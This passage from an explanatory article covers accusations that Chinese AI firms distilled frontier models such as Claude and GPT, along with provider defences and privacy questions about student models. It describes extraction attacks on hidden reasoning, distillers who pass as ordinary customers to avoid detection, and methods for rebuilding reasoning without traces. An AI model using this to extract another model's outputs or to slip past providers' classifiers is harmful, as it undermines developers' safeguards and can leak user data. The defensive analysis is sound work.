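The US government supports the accusations. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites a White House memorandum of 23 April that describes deliberate, industrial-scale activity by foreign entities based mainly in China. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports the agencies' claim that these companies obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies stressed that distillation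 is a legitimate technique.

Besides the loss of business, the companies object to the safety risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that a copy may reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures. A teacher that refuses to help with a cyberattack can still teach a student to find flaws in software, and the student's owner may never train it to refuse anything. But the owner can add safeguards after distillation, so the risk depends on what the owner does.

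### Denials and doubts

Moonshot AI denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The denial was only about Kimi K3 and came before OpenAI's September statement, so it doesn't cover the later charge that people linked to Moonshot had tried to extract hidden reasoning.

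Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic describes the kinds of data behind its conclusions but doesn't publish the data. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to tell him more "for security reasons". The secrecy is understandable, because publishing the details could teach the next group how to avoid detection, but it means readers have to trust companies that compete with the accused. Several companies and the US agencies have named some of the same firms, which lends the accusations some support, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data.

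Evidence that a company collected answers also doesn't show how much its models gained from them. Anthropic writes that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' strategy. Testing either claim would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, and only the accused companies could do that with their own models. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI called the extraction attempts in the July campaign "not necessarily successful" and did not give a success rate.

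One stage of OLMo 2 13B's later training used 939,000 examples. The exchanges attributed to MiniMax are about 14 times that number, which would be plenty for this kind of training even if most were useless. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek are about a sixth of the OLMo figure. They could have improved particular skills, but they are a small part of what a leading model needs. These comparisons are rough, because one long programming task may involve many exchanges and because answers used for grading train a student model in a different way.

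Anthropic also has a political interest in the question. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued in its February post that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are. This interest is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't justify dismissing Anthropic's account.

Another objection is that the accusers built their own models from other people's work. The Decoder notes the irony of Google and OpenAI complaining about data theft. The Munich lyrics ruling, which OpenAI has appealed, and Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz* lend the objection some support. The companies can reply that the alleged distillers broke a contract and used false accounts, whereas most people who wrote web pages had no contract with an AI company. That explains why the legal claims differ, but it is little comfort to the writers, who never had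 the chance to set terms. The objection is strongest against Google's description of distillation as intellectual property theft, since Google also trains on text that others wrote. But it only affects whether the companies deserve sympathy, not whether their accusations are true.

### Defences against distillation

A provider sells its model's answers, so it can't prevent copying by withholding them. It can look for customers who appear to be training a copy, such as those who send tens of thousands of similar requests through coordinated accounts, and it can make the answers less useful for training.

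On 12 October Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the reasoning extracted from Claude by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company controls how reasoning data move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and bans, limits or charges persistent offenders. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue as a result. It says the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, which could still mean blocking up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests.

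All these figures come from Anthropic. The size of the fall is also hard to measure, because a provider can count only the harvesting it detects. If some distillers had learned to pass for ordinary customers, the count would drop even though they were still collecting data.

OpenAI's figures come from an internal test in which six automated attackers adapted their approach to the system's responses. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the success rate for recovering reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If the 16,000 requests seen in July had succeeded at the rates for earlier requests, they would have yielded about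 8,640 pieces of reasoning at the 54.0% rate and about 32 at the 0.2% rate. A distiller needs large quantities of reasoning, so a fall of that size would matter even though some attempts still work. But human attackers may find approaches that the six automated ones did not.

Protecting hidden reasoning also protects customers. In August 2026, researchers reported finding credentials and personal data in hidden reasoning within publicly shared logs. Such details may come from the customer's own conversation rather than the training data. The Tribune reports that OpenAI has since closed a flaw that could have let someone who held another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents.

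*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, an academic paper, explores two ways of rewriting the reasoning that customers can see. One makes the reasoning less useful for training a student model, which discourages copying. The other adds a watermark, a hidden pattern that could later show up in the student and help the developer prove that copying took place. The rewritten reasoning still has to be clear and correct for paying customers, and that clarity may also make it useful for training a student.

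Hiding the reasoning completely doesn't solve the problem either. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (March 2026) shows that someone can generate plausible reasoning from a question and its final answer, with or without a summary. According to *TraceForge*, students trained on this reconstructed reasoning can outperform students trained on answers alone and, in some settings, students trained on the original reasoning. The method did less well on programming, where the style and format of the reconstructed text didn't fit the task.

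The reconstructed reasoning doesn't have to match what the teacher wrote, because a distiller wants a student that solves problems, and any sound route to the right answer can help with that. The success rates in OpenAI's test measure how often attackers recovered the real reasoning, so they don't show how well distillation works without it. A provider can make distillation slower and more expensive, but the good answers it sells can still be used as training material.

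### Whether a student inherits memorised data

A student has no access to its teacher's training data, but the teacher's answers may contain some of it. If the teacher writes a memorised telephone number in an answer, the student trains on that number. A number that appears in one answer in a million would appear about 16 times in 16 million exchanges, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. If the teacher has memorised the number but never writes it in an answer, the student can't learn it from the text.

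The information that passes to the student therefore depends on the questions the distiller asks. The campaigns that Anthropic described concentrated on programming, reasoning and tool use. The answers they collected would be more likely to include memorised code, perhaps with an access key left in it, than a stranger's medical history. A distiller who asked for continuations of novels would collect more of the teacher's memorised prose.

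Probabilities can carry information that never appears as text. Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed faces from their copy of a face-recognition model, which is direct evidence that a copy can inherit sensitive information from the original. Their case was unusually favourable because the model had one class for each person, so a good copy had to learn what each person looked like. A language model, by contrast, can do well at arithmetic or programming without containing anybody's address.

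Finding a training passage in a student doesn't prove that it came from the teacher, since both models may have trained on the same web pages. Distillation could also lead the student to reproduce text it had memorised before, as fine-tuning on novels did in Liu and colleagues' book experiments.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by planting canaries in the teacher's training data, distilling a student, and measuring the canaries' exposure in the student. They would then measure the same canaries' exposure in a second student, whose teacher had trained on the same data without the canaries. Any consistent difference between the students must have come through the teacher's answers. Repeating the test with text alone and with probabilities would show which of them transmits the canaries.

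If a teacher is trained with differential privacy, its ε and δ also apply to a student trained on its answers, however many answers the student uses, as long as the builder chooses the questions without looking at the protected records. The student then depends on those records only through the teacher. The guarantee covers only the teacher's training data, so anything the student learned elsewhere needs its own protection.

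An output filter on the teacher also helps, because the student can't train on text that the filter blocks. Deleting a person's record from the teacher doesn't remove it from students that have already learned it from earlier answers, and the developer may not know who owns those students.
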